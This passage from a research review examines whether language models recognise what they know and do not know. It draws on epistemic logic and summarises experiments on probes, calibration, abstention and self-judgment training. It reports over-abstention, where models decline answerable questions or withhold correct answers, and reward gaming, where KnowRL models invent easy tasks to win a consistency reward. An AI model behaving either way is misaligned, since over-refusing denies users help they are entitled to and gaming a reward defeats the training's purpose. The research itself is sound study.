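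A language model's replies about its own knowledge resemble the output of such an algorithm. But combining two kinds of knowledge does not always produce a testable claim. The algorithm is part of the agent's local state, so the agent automatically has ascribed knowledge of whether it has algorithmic knowledge. Similarly, a model's weights and context fix the probability of every reply it could give. So on the ascribed reading, the model knows how likely it is to give each reply, even if it predicts its own replies badly.

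### Knowledge that a probe can read

Researchers can train a probe to tell true statements from false ones using a model's hidden states, but a probe that succeeds has not necessarily found the model's beliefs. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for treating an internal representation as a belief, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

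| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right about statements on which we expect the model to have true beliefs |
| Coherence | It is roughly consistent across logical combinations and rewordings of statements |
| Uniformity | The same method of decoding works across different subjects |
| Use | The model uses the representation, in the way one would expect of a belief, to produce its output |

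Accuracy matters because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well, but it is a weak test by itself. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained accurate probes on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France". Herrmann and Levinstein tested such probes on negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences. The probes had apparently found something that accompanies truth only in sentences without "not".

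Checking for coherence catches this error, and researchers can do it without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model should not believe both that it is even and that it is odd. However, a representation of what most Westerners believe could also pass this check. Uniformity helps to rule out such substitutes, because a representation that works across many subjects is more likely to work on statements whose truth the researchers do not know. There is some weak evidence against uniformity, since Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found cases in which even positive and negative statements about cities seemed to have different truth directions in a model's hidden states.

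To test whether a model uses a representation, researchers have to change it and see what happens. Marks and Tegmark took hidden states that seemed to represent a statement as true, changed them to represent it as false, and checked how this affected the model's own true-or-false answers. If the answers get systematically worse, the model was probably using the representation.

These conditions also suggest what second-order knowledge would require inside a model. A probe that predicts whether the model's answer is correct meets only the accuracy condition. It might be detecting something as simple as how familiar the subject is to the model. The representation the probe detects would count as the model's belief that it knows the answer only if it also influenced what the model does, for example whether it answers or declines.

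### Stable correct answering

Many researchers say a model knows a fact if it correctly completes one sentence about it, even though the model may answer differently when the wording changes. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) considers what else knowledge might require by adapting five definitions from philosophy. It uses several of them to examine whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, knows that platypuses are mammals.

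| Definition | The model knows p if | Does it know that platypuses are mammals? |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | p is true, the model is confident of p and of everything that follows from p, and it believes nothing that implies p is false | No |
| Justified true belief | p is true, the model is confident of p, and there is a justification for p | Yes |
| Virtue | p is true, and the model believes p only because it aims at the truth | Not tested |
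| Prediction | The model probably meets the true-belief standard for p and its relevant consequences | Yes |
| Sui generis (knowledge as a basic notion) | p is in the model's "knowledge bank" | Not tested |

The model replied that platypuses are mammals, that mammals do not lay eggs, and that platypuses lay eggs. The last two replies together imply that platypuses are not mammals, so the model fails the true-belief definition. It passes the prediction definition because "mammals do not lay eggs" is right in most cases. It passes the justification definition because it could correctly explain, step by step, why platypuses count as mammals.

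Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists. Philosophers agreed most often with the virtue definition (62%), and 57% of computer scientists agreed with it too. Only 11% of philosophers and 34% of computer scientists thought that language models at the time had knowledge.

Fierro and colleagues mostly build on S4 when they translate the definitions into logic. S4 includes axiom 4, so they assume positive introspection without testing it. Their definitions give little reason to assume it. "The model knows that platypuses are mammals" does not follow logically from "platypuses are mammals", so a model could be confident that platypuses are mammals, and of everything that follows from that, and still doubt that it knows they are.

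*KScope* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured stability directly. It collected 100 answers to each question from each of nine models, using 20 paraphrases of the question, and used statistical tests to sort the model's knowledge of the answer into five categories. The model is consistently correct or consistently wrong if a single answer clearly leads. Its knowledge is conflicting if several answers share the lead, and there are two such categories, depending on whether the correct answer is among them. Knowledge is absent if no answer leads or most replies are invalid.

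A single measure of uncertainty leaves out information about the pattern of a model's answers. A model that splits its answers 45%, 45% and 10% has almost the same entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, as one that splits them 60%, 20% and 20%, but only the second has a clear favourite. If that favourite is right, the second model counts as consistently correct even though it is wrong 40% of the time. A test of introspection would need a stricter standard, such as 95 correct answers out of 100.

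The categories also separate two kinds of ignorance that matter for axiom 5. A model with no leading answer resembles an agent with no belief about the answer. In Stalnaker's system, such an agent always knows that it does not know. A consistently wrong model resembles an agent with a false belief, for which axiom 5 fails in his system. The model or its user could detect the first kind of ignorance from varied answers, but could not detect the second this way.

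### What the model says it knows

If Kp means only that the model says it knows p, axiom 4 requires the model to say that it knows that it knows p whenever it says that it knows p. A model that agrees with everything would pass. Axiom T, which requires whatever is known to be true, would fail because a model can say it knows something false. Self-reports alone can show whether a model describes itself consistently, but not whether the description is right.

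Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, show that a language model's account of its choices can differ from the pattern in those choices, even when the pattern is stable. They had language models choose between two options that differed in four attributes, such as two drugs that differed in efficacy, safety, durability and how easily patients keep taking them. They then fitted a statistical model to each language model's past choices to estimate how much weight it gave each attribute. Across the models and settings they tested, the statistical model predicted 80% of choices on new problems. The attribute that the language model named as most important matched the one that the statistical model identified only 61% of the time.

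The reports were not arbitrary, since the language models almost never named an irrelevant attribute, such as the thickness of the border on a drug's label. Some of the mismatches may also come from the statistical model, which is an approximation. The experiment concerns reasons for choices rather than knowledge of facts, but it illustrates why a test of introspection needs to measure behaviour as well as collect reports.

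### Combining the readings

The most direct test treats reliably correct answers as first-order knowledge and the model's reports about whether it can answer as second-order knowledge. Axiom 4 then requires the model to report that it can answer a question whenever it reliably answers it correctly, so an omission violates the axiom. Axiom 5 requires the model to report that it can't answer whenever it does not reliably answer correctly, which an illusion violates.

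Researchers can also test other combinations, such as whether a probe detects stable correct answering or whether the model reports what the probe detects. *Reasoning About Knowledge* rejects the idea of one "true" notion of knowledge and says the choice depends on the application. For someone deciding whether to rely on a model, its answers and reports matter most, because they are all that most users see.

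If the inner K stands for what a model knows and the outer K for what it reports, axiom 4 no longer follows from axioms T and 5. The proof needs axiom T to hold for the outer K, but reports can be false. A model that always replies "I cannot answer that" recognises all of its ignorance but none of its knowledge, so it satisfies axiom 5 and fails axiom 4. Researchers therefore have to test axioms 4 and 5 separately.

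Researchers also need to decide how to treat the reply "I'm not sure". A model that always gave it would produce no omissions or illusions, just as an algorithm that always returns "?" is sound, but it would satisfy neither axiom. Researchers can require a yes or no, or count such replies separately. The wording of the second-order question matters too. A model that uses "know" only for complete certainty may answer no to "Do you know the answer?", while "Would you answer this correctly?" is closer to what researchers measure.

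### Knowing an answer instead of a proposition

The axioms concern propositions, but most tests consist of questions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hintikka analysed knowing who someone is as knowing the answer to a question. On that analysis, a model knows what the capital of Burkina Faso is if there is some city x that the model knows is the capital, written ∃x K(the capital is x). This is stronger than K∃x(the capital is x), which requires the model to know only that the country has a capital.

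Whether a model assesses its knowledge before or after answering also affects what second-order knowledge it claims. A model that says "I can answer that" before answering claims to know that there is some answer it knows. If it first answers "Ouagadougou" and then judges that answer, it claims to know that it knows this particular proposition.

For an ideal agent that knows the capital is Ouagadougou, the two claims are equivalent. Suppose the agent also knows that it knows what the capital is. Then in every world it cannot rule out, the capital is Ouagadougou and the agent knows what the capital is. By axiom T, the answer it knows there must be true, so that answer must be Ouagadougou. The agent therefore knows that it knows that the capital is Ouagadougou. A language model need not draw such conclusions. It might recognise a familiar topic and predict success without having retrieved the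 answer, or judge a stated answer correctly after predicting that it could not produce one.

Questions are better than propositions for testing axiom 5. Nobody can know a false proposition, so a model does not know that Nairobi is the capital of Burkina Faso. But it can recognise that it doesn't know this simply by knowing the right capital. A test full of false propositions would therefore give the model credit for recognising its ignorance when it was using its knowledge of capitals or other facts. A model with no correct answer to a question cannot pass this way.

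Guesses are also less likely to be right on open questions than on true-or-false ones, where a guess is right half the time. But with open questions, we have to decide what counts as an answer. Burkina Faso has six neighbours, and a model that can name only two of them knows the answer to "Name a country that borders Burkina Faso" but not to "Which countries border Burkina Faso?"

### From axioms to rates

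Suppose researchers ask a model 1,000 questions and, in separate conversations, ask whether it can answer each one. For now, we will count a single correct answer as knowledge.

| | Says "I can answer" | Says "I cannot answer" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers correctly | 570 | 30 (omissions) | 600 |
| Answers wrongly | 280 (illusions) | 120 | 400 |

Positive introspection holds in 570 (95%) of the 600 cases where the model knows the answer, and negative introspection holds in 120 (30%) of the 400 cases where it does not.

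Neither rate alone shows whether a model can tell what it knows. A model that always says yes scores 100% for positive introspection and 0% for negative, and one that always says no scores the reverse. A model that says yes at random 70% of the time scores about 70% and 30%. In each case the two rates add up to 1, so the sum minus 1 is 0 for any model whose answers are unrelated to whether it knows, and 1 for a model that is always right. In the example, the result is 0.95 + 0.30 − 1 = 0.25.

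The same number, 0.25, is the difference between how often the model says yes when it can answer (95%) and when it cannot (70%). Statisticians call this difference Youden's index. For a judge that only says yes or no, the AUROC is halfway between the index and 1, here 0.625. The index does not show which way the model errs. A model that said yes 30% of the time when it could answer and 5% when it could not would also score 0.25, but it would mostly underrate itself, so researchers need to report both rates as well.

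The overall share of correct judgments is a poor substitute for the two rates because it also depends on how many questions the model can answer. In the example, the share is 69%, compared with 60% for a model that always says yes. If the model could answer 900 of the 1,000 questions and kept the same two rates, 88.5% of its judgments would be correct. A model that always says yes would then score 90%, even though its judgments are uninformative.

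The rates also don't measure how far a user should trust the model's report. They measure how often the model reports correctly given whether it knows the answer, but a user has only the report to go on. When the model says yes, it answers correctly in 570 of 850 cases, or 67%, which is little better than its 60% overall. When it says no, it would answer wrongly in 120 of 150 cases, or 80%. Its "no" is therefore quite informative, even though it says no to less than a third of the questions it would get wrong.

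### When a correct yes falls short

Some of the 570 correct yeses may not express second-order knowledge. The model may even lack first-order knowledge in some of these cases, because its answer was a lucky guess. Suppose each question had three options, and the model knew 400 answers and guessed the other 600. About 200 guesses would be right, giving the same 600 correct answers. A model with perfect introspection would say yes to the 400 answers it knew and no to the rest. The test would count the noes for the 200 correct guesses as omissions and give the model only 67% for positive introspection.

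Repeated sampling removes many of these guesses, but it also changes the rates. Suppose that 100 of the 600 correct answers in the table are unstable, and that the model said yes to 95 of those questions. If knowledge requires stability, the model knows 500 answers and says yes to 475 of them, so positive introspection remains at 95%. It doesn't know the other 500 and says no to only 125 of them, so negative introspection falls from 30% to 25%, even though the model's replies haven't changed.

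The model's yes may also be correct by luck. The model says yes to 70% of the questions it gets wrong. If it said yes at the same rate to the questions it gets right, it would still produce 420 correct yeses, so only the other 150 reflect any ability to tell the two groups apart. A model that says yes to nearly every question on a familiar topic fails Williamson's safety condition even when its yes is correct, because it could easily have said yes to a similar question that it gets wrong.

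A model may also say yes to one wording of "Can you answer this?" and no to another, in which case a single yes is weak evidence that it knows that it knows. Researchers can check for this by asking in several different wordings, as they do when testing whether answers are stable. Even a stable and accurate yes might be based only on how difficult the question is, which an outside observer could judge equally well. Whether models also have access to information about themselves that observers lack is a separate question.

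### Why rates matter more than counterexamples

An axiom is a universal claim, so one genuine counterexample refutes it. The model in the table has 30 apparent counterexamples to axiom 4 and 280 to axiom 5. Some may be due to chance, since software usually picks each token partly at random. A convincing counterexample to axiom 4 would be a question that the model answers correctly almost every time, even though it almost always says it can't.

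Finding a single counterexample would settle little in practice. Users can safely ignore a model's mistaken claims to know something if they occur once in 10,000 questions, but not if they occur in 70% of the cases where the model lacks the answer.

A finite test also cannot establish an axiom. If a model made no omissions on 600 questions it could answer, its true omission rate on similar questions could still be 0.5%, because a model with that rate has about a 5% chance of making none in 600 attempts.

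The rates also depend on the questions. Researchers could raise almost any model's score for negative introspection by adding questions it clearly can't answer, such as how many coins a particular stranger has in their pocket. It is harder for a model to judge whether it knows the answer to a question it only just gets right or wrong, as Williamson's argument would lead us to expect. Two models given the same 1,000 questions will know different answers, so their rates are calculated from different sets of questions. A model that misses only obscure facts may recognise its ignorance more easily than one that also repeats common misconceptions.

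## Do models recognise what they know?

Models almost always recognise that they can answer easy questions. On harder ones, they have recognised from under 20% to over 90% of the answers they know, depending on the model, its training and how researchers ask. This percentage is the measured rate of positive introspection (axiom 4), and the known answers a model fails to recognise are its omissions.

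### Grading an answer and predicting one

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, introduced two measures that researchers still use. For the first, P(True), the model proposes an answer to a question. The researchers then show it the question with that answer and ask whether the answer is true. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "true". For the second, P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", they train the model to predict from the question alone how likely it is to answer correctly. If it gets a question right in 20 of 30 attempts, for example, the ideal prediction is about 0.67.

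Larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions when the questions were in the right format. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 70% of the time when it assigns a probability of 70%. P(True) also gave encouraging results on open-ended tasks and improved with model size. P(True) improved further when the model was shown many of its own sampled answers before judging one, according to Anthropic's page on *Language models (mostly) know what they know*.

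On tasks outside P(IK)'s training, models could still predict to some extent which questions they would get right, but their probabilities were poorly calibrated. Probabilities that were too low across a whole task would produce many omissions, even if they ranked the questions correctly. P(IK) rose appropriately when the prompt included a relevant source text or a hint for a mathematical problem.

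Both measures require researchers to choose the format or train the predictor. They show that a model can access information about its own knowledge, but not that it would use this information unprompted.

### Choosing whether to answer

A model that talks about its confidence may be imitating how people talk about theirs. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, avoided this problem by testing what models do rather than what they say. Ackerman first recorded which questions each model answered correctly in an ordinary test. In the "Delegate Game", the model then saw a fictional teammate's marks on 50 other questions, so it could estimate how good the teammate was. For each new question, it could answer or delegate to the teammate, and the goal was to maximise the team's correct answers. A model that recognises what it knows should tend to keep the questions it can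 answer.

A model could also do well by delegating questions that would look hard to anyone. Ackerman therefore statistically controlled for topic, question length, human difficulty ratings and similar cues. For some models, the controls included the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the highest remaining correlation between knowing an answer and choosing to give it was 0.3, where 1 would be perfect. The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and included GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1. Many of the correlations were statistically significant, and newer models tended to do better, but few models succeeded on all four sets. At a correlation of 0.3, a model that knows half the answers and chooses to answer half the questions would answer 65% of the questions it knows and 35% of those it does not.

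Ackerman also compared the models' choices with their uncertainty in the ordinary test, measured by how widely they spread their probability over the answer options. The correlation was nearly 0.5 for the best model. The models thus made some use of an internal signal of confidence, although the signal was an imperfect guide to whether they were right.

Delegating a known answer is not always a mistake, since a model that is 60% sure should delegate to a teammate who is right 80% of the time. But some of the delegation was clearly misguided. Nearly 30% of the question features that significantly predicted delegation belonged to questions the models did better on. For instance, several models delegated more of the factual questions with numerical answers, although they were unusually good at answering these.

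The model may simply start to produce an answer and delegate if no answer stands out. To test this, Ackerman had the model first give only its decision, then showed it the question again if it had chosen to answer. The effect shrank but did not disappear.

Question format seemed at first to matter a great deal. In an interim report on the project, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know or know what they're going to say?*, eight of 11 models were more accurate on the multiple-choice science questions they chose to answer than on the whole set. Only two of the 11 showed the same pattern on short-answer factual questions. Rewriting the factual questions as multiple choice helped several models, and rewriting the science questions as short answer hurt them. Perhaps models can recognise a correct answer when shown one but cannot tell whether they could recall it.

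A closer look at the errors weakened this explanation. Accuracy on the chosen questions also falls when a model delegates too much, or when it replaces a correct answer from the first test with a wrong one. Such changes lower accuracy more in the short-answer format, where an uncertain model has almost no chance of guessing correctly. The gap between formats largely disappeared once the analysis also included delegated questions. In the later paper, the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.08), though a modest advantage for multiple choice remains possible.

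### Does confidence cause the choice?

The Delegate Game shows that confidence and behaviour are correlated. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tests whether confidence causes the behaviour.

The first experiment measured how often models withhold answers. GPT-4o answered 637 of 1,000 four-option factual questions correctly when it had to pick an option. When it could also abstain, it gave 300 correct answers and 134 wrong ones, and abstained on the other 566. It answered only 434 questions, so it must have abstained on at least 203 (32%) of the 637 it had got right. If every answer it gave in the second test matched its answer in the first, it abstained on 337 of them (53%).

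Some of the 637 correct answers were lucky guesses, and withholding those was reasonable. The prompt also encouraged caution by warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although they all had one, and by advising the model to be "safe".

Kumaran and colleagues calculated GPT-4o's confidence from its token probabilities in the first test. This confidence was by far the best predictor of when the model abstained, with an effect about ten times that of question difficulty or of features such as topic. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%, so it withheld many answers that were more likely right than wrong.

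To test for causation, the researchers changed the hidden states of Gemma 3 27B, a Google model. They averaged its hidden states on 25 questions where it had high confidence and on 25 where it had low confidence, and took the difference between the two averages. They then added this difference to the hidden states, or subtracted it, while the model worked on 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of the questions when pushed towards low confidence and on 7.0% when pushed towards high confidence.

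Gemma's accuracy on the questions it answered changed much less, from 59.2% to 53.7%. It therefore correctly answered about 20% of all the questions in the first condition and about 50% in the second. Some of the extra correct answers may have been lucky guesses, but the intervention seems mainly to have changed whether Gemma gave answers it already had.

The researchers' definition of high confidence makes the result a little harder to interpret. They measured confidence in the best answer minus confidence in abstaining, so the direction they added may partly represent an inclination to abstain. They estimate that 67% of the effect came from shifts in confidence and 26% from a change in how confidence led to a decision. But their measure of the shift also includes confidence in abstaining, which is close to the behaviour they wanted to explain.

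In another experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to abstain from answering if its confidence was below a stated threshold. When its measured confidence was 80%, it abstained about half the time even with a threshold of 46%. The instructions changed how often it abstained, but it still abstained more often than they called for.

A model can also act on its confidence without knowing that it knows. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) warns that token probabilities measure how fluently a model produces an answer and may not reflect any judgment about what it knows.

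### When knowledge changes

If a model's judgment of whether it can answer a question depends on what it knows now, that judgment should change when its knowledge does. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* by training models on facts. Psychologists use "feeling of knowing" for the sense that one could recall an answer. Fu and colleagues use it for the model's judgment, without implying that the model feels anything.

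The researchers asked seven models trivia questions and separately asked each model whether it could answer each one correctly. They scored each judgment by dividing the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", and counted a score above 0.5 as a yes. They then trained the models on questions and answers and repeated both tests on questions left out of the training. Finally, they trained the updated models to judge whether they could answer.

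Each cell below gives the results before training, after training on facts, and after the further training on judgments. Six of the models are versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and one is Meta's Llama 3.1. The number in each name is the model's size in billions of weights.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | AUROC | Omissions (%) | Illusions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20 → 22 → 22 | 0.519 → 0.503 → 0.730 | 85 → 98 → 75 | 28 → 1 → 7 |
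| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35 → 41 → 40 | 0.529 → 0.494 → 0.777 | 38 → 36 → 26 | 56 → 62 → 35 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39 → 51 → 50 | 0.739 → 0.519 → 0.790 | 68 → 86 → 27 | 8 → 18 → 28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53 → 60 → 60 | 0.724 → 0.682 → 0.824 | 20 → 39 → 8 | 51 → 36 → 57 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66 → 72 → 71 | 0.762 → 0.766 → 0.830 | 19 → 15 → 2 | 50 → 59 → 79 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68 → 72 → 72 | 0.819 → 0.793 → 0.839 | 8 → 8 → 5 | 62 → 73 → 65 |
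| Llama-3.1-8B | 74 → 76 → 76 | 0.672 → 0.634 → 0.735 | 16 → 25 → 2 | 81 → 70 → 95 |

Training on facts made all seven models more accurate, but AUROC fell in six of them. The largest change was in Qwen2.5-3B, whose accuracy rose by 12 points while its AUROC fell by 0.220, to almost the level of guessing. Out of every 1,000 questions, it could answer about 510 after training, up from about 390, but it recognised that it knew the answer to only about 71 of these, down from about 125.

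After training on facts, omissions rose in four models, fell in two and stayed level in one. Illusions rose in four and fell in three. The training therefore did not make models consistently more cautious or more confident.

The test questions were new to the models, so the higher accuracy cannot come from memorised answers. The training presumably made the models better at producing facts they already had. In a separate experiment, Fu and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-7B new facts. On the taught questions, its accuracy rose from 68.0% to 87.4%, while its AUROC fell from 0.702 to 0.458. It now claimed it could answer almost everything, so illusions were the main error.

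They also tried MEMIT, a technique that edits chosen facts directly in a model's weights. After they edited 200 facts, accuracy on those facts rose from 3.5% to 64.0%, and AUROC fell from 0.594 to 0.553. This drop was much smaller than the one for Qwen2.5-3B. The size of the drop also varied between runs. In a separate set of experiments, Qwen2.5-7B's AUROC fell by 0.143 after training on facts, compared with 0.042 in the table.

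### Where the judgment forms

One possible explanation is that the model stores facts in one place and forms the judgment in another. To find where the judgment forms, Fu and colleagues used causal tracing, a method from earlier research on where models store facts. They corrupted the part of the input that names the question's subject, which disrupted the model's yes-or-no judgment. They then restored the original hidden states one layer at a time to see which layers brought the judgment back.

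The effect was strongest about two-thirds of the way through the network, whereas the earlier research had located facts about one-third of the way through. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the peak stayed at layer 20 or 21 across six versions of the judgment prompt, including ones that replaced "yes" and "no" with numbers or letters.

Changes to the weights of Qwen2.5-7B show a similar pattern, although the comparison is not exact because the earlier research studied different models. Training on facts mostly changed early and middle layers, while training on judgments mostly changed late ones. This would explain why a model can improve its answers without updating its judgments. Fu and colleagues add that the location depends partly on the prompt and on which hidden states they restore, so it does not identify a single centre for self-judgment.

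### How far training repaired it

The training on judgments raised every model's AUROC above its original value and reduced omissions below their original level, but illusions ended up above theirs in five of the seven models. Llama-3.1-8B recognised 98% of the answers it knew, but it also claimed to know 95% of those it did not. It had become better at ranking questions, but nearly all of them now scored above the cut-off of 0.5.

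Fu and colleagues designed a fuller method with three stages:

1. They trained the model on its own sampled responses, correcting only the words that gave a wrong answer. This was meant to disturb its judgment less than ordinary training does. They saved snapshots of the model along the way.
2. They trained a separate set of weights to judge, for each snapshot, whether that version of the model could answer. The same question could have the label "no" early on and "yes" later, so the judgment had to follow the model's current knowledge.
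3. They rewarded the model for combining a correct judgment with a suitable response. A yes followed by a correct answer earned 2 points, for example, and a no to a question it could answer cost 1.

The results for Qwen2.5-7B on new questions were:

| Stage | Accuracy | AUROC | Omissions | Illusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 67.2% | 0.688 | 12.2% | 68.3% |
| After stage 1 | 67.9% | 0.603 | 28.3% | 60.1% |
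| After stage 2 | 69.9% | 0.770 | 18.7% | 47.8% |
| After stage 3 | 69.2% | 0.809 | 18.4% | 43.2% |

The final model was much better at telling what it knew from what it did not, because it had fewer illusions. Omissions were still more common than before the update, so the repair did not fully restore positive introspection. The model correctly answered 96.1% of the questions it had been taught, but it said it could not answer 24.0% of those it got right, up from 10.9% before the update.

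The training also needs repeating when the model's knowledge changes. When the researchers updated that knowledge three times, the AUROC of a judgment trained only after the first round fell from 0.798 to 0.754, while that of a judgment retrained each round stayed near 0.80. Training does not help every model. Two older Llama 2 models stayed at 0.500 even after training on judgments.

### Is agreement evidence of truth?

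Fu and colleagues needed to know which answers were correct to train the judgment. In *KnowRL*, Kale and Dhami (2025) tried to do without this information. A model invents tasks that it considers feasible or infeasible for itself, then judges each task eight times. The reward is the share of the eight judgments that agree with the majority, so six "feasible" and two "infeasible" judgments give a reward of 0.75.

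All eight judgments come from the same model and can share the same mistake. A model that wrongly judged a task feasible eight times would receive the full reward. Agreement would be good evidence if the errors were independent. If each judgment were right 70% of the time, eight independent judgments that all agreed would be right in more than 99% of cases.

Fu and colleagues found evidence of a related problem. Their trained judgment of whether Qwen2.5-7B could answer a question was more confident when the model's answers were consistent, even if they were all wrong. On 1,149 questions that the model had answered wrongly in all 16 attempts, the average confidence score was 0.41 when the wrong answers varied most and 0.81 when the model nearly always gave the same one.

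KnowRL's main result, reported by Kale and Dhami, is a 28% relative gain in accuracy, from 33.56% to 43.12%, for a Llama model with 8 billion weights. "Accuracy" here means that the model's later judgment of a task matched the label it had given when it invented the task. A model can therefore also raise its score by becoming more consistent, so the result does not settle whether models recognise what they know.

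The model's improvement on SelfAware, an external set of answerable and unanswerable questions, is better evidence. Its F1 score, which combines the share of unanswerable questions it flags with the share of its flags that are correct, rose from 56.12% to 63.11%. But SelfAware's labels record whether a question has an answer at all, and a model may not know the answer to an answerable question. The result suggests that the training taught the model something about which questions are answerable, but it does not show better positive introspection.

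Kale and Dhami also noticed that models learned to invent very simple or very complex tasks, with wording that made agreement easy. They added filters to remove such tasks, which makes the reward harder to exploit, but the reward still does not depend on what the model can actually do.

### Needless refusals in current models

Most of the models in the training experiments are small, and newer models rarely refuse easy questions. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) tested models without a search tool on questions with widely known answers, and none abstained on more than 0.5% of them. But the same models abstained on 43% to 77% of questions about news from after their training. Part of this difference came from sensitivity to wording, so it is weaker evidence of self-knowledge.

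Models seem worse at recognising what they know when the questions are harder. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Every model scored between 50% and 75% on items about the limits of its knowledge, and none reliably distinguished what it knew from what it did not.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AwarenessBench*, had 18 models answer very difficult questions and then say, yes or no, whether they knew how to solve them. The median model scored far below people on self-awareness. But the human score also covers recognising one's own writing, which the researchers set at 100% for people, so the gap is little evidence about how well models recognise what they know. The test also counts correct yeses and correct noes together, so its score doesn't show the omission rate.

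Studies of refusal come closer to measuring omissions. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) defines the over-abstention rate as the share of answerable questions that a model declines. This equals the omission rate only if the model would have answered all of those questions correctly; otherwise, some of the refusals are justified.

The rate also depends on how the researchers present the choice. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) found that listing "none" among the answer options made 10 of 11 models abstain more often on questions that did have a correct answer.

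An example in the prompt can have a similar effect. *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026) asked 13 models questions about medical reports. When the prompt included a sample question that the report could not answer, the models refused 272 answerable questions that they had previously answered. They had scored 0.701 on those questions and 0.745 on the ones they still answered, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The models became more cautious without getting much better at choosing which questions to refuse. However, the answers were in the reports, so the study tested reading more than stored knowledge.

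### How often axiom 4 holds

For widely known facts, recent models behave at least 99% of the time as if they know that they know. On other questions the rate varies, even for one model. Before any update, Qwen2.5-7B recognised 88% of the answers it knew on one set of trivia questions, but only 39% on SelfAware, where it could answer far fewer questions.

Context can change a model's judgment of what it knows even more than the choice of questions does. Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to judge its knowledge, then put a few unrelated words in front of each question. The model's average score for "I can answer" fell from 0.60 to 0.18, although its accuracy rose slightly, from 40.8% to 42.4%. On mathematical problems, showing the trained model its own full reasoning raised the AUROC of its judgment from 0.60 to 0.91, meaning it was much better at recognising which problems it could solve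 once it had worked through them.

GPT-4o abstained less as its confidence rose, which partly fits Williamson's margin-for-error argument. But the argument does not explain why unrelated words make a model deny knowledge it still has, or why models delegate the kinds of questions they answer best. A better reasoner could avoid these failures, whether or not Williamson is right.

Most of these experiments counted a single correct answer as knowledge, so some of the answers that models failed to recognise as known were probably lucky guesses. This makes it harder to say how often models overlook *stable* knowledge.

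## Do models recognise what they do not know?

How well a model recognises its ignorance depends on why it is ignorant. Models often decline questions about people they have never come across, but they rarely notice when they have learned something false. Training matters too. One leading Anthropic model gives a wrong answer to about 70% of the hard factual questions it fails to answer correctly, while one of Google's does so for only 4%.

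### Three ways to lack an answer

A model may lack a correct answer because the question has none, because the model never learned it, or because it learned a false one. In the first two cases, the question can contain a clue. An unanswerable question often has an odd premise or a missing detail, and a question about an obscure person contains an unfamiliar name. A model that has learned to link Burkina Faso with the wrong city has no such clue, because the country is familiar and the model answers readily and gives the same answer when asked again.

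False associations are therefore the hardest case for negative introspection (axiom 5), and the only one of the three in which Stalnaker's agent fails it. The agent has perfect access to its own beliefs, but this access does not reveal which of them are false.

### Questions without answers

AbstentionBench, a benchmark by Kirichenko and colleagues, mixes answerable and unanswerable questions so that a model cannot do well by declining every question. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) used 8,220 of these questions. Of those, 3,678 are unanswerable for one of six reasons.

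| Reason | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing context | A mathematical problem that never defines one of its variables |
| Nobody knows the answer | Is the number of stars in the Milky Way even? |
| False premise | When did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize? |
| Subjective question | Is it better to live in a city or in the country? |
| Unclear intent | Who won the World Cup? (with no year or sport) |
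| Out-of-date knowledge | A question whose answer has changed since the model's training |

Not all of these tests measure self-knowledge. A model can reject the question about Einstein because it knows that he won only one Nobel Prize. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) suggests that models that fail such tests are answering a different question, such as "When did Einstein win his only Nobel Prize?", which would be more a reading error than a failure of introspection.

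Multiple-choice tests can have the same problem. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) asks models each question twice, once with the right answer among the options and once with another wrong answer in its place. In the second version, only abstaining counts as correct. A model that knows the right answer can see that none of the options match, so it can pass by using its knowledge of the Arctic.

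Models still answer many questions that have no answer. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion weights. Just before each reply, they compared the model's scores for two tokens: the likeliest one to begin an answer and the likeliest one to begin an abstention, such as "I don't know". The answer token scored higher on an average of 27% of the unanswerable questions, with a range from 11% to 41% across the models. The higher-scoring option matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases.

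The difference between the two scores separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, so the models responded to some difference between the two kinds of question. Nguyen and colleagues found that some parts of each network push towards answering in earlier layers, while others push towards abstaining in later layers, often too weakly to change the outcome. They conclude that the models fail to act on a signal they already have. However, that signal might come from the wording of the question rather than from any assessment of what the model knows.

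More reasoning does not reliably help. According to *PhantomBench* (2026), AbstentionBench found that fine-tuning models for reasoning made them worse at abstaining. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes models trained by reinforcement learning (training that rewards good outputs) that invented a problem's missing conditions and then answered confidently.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

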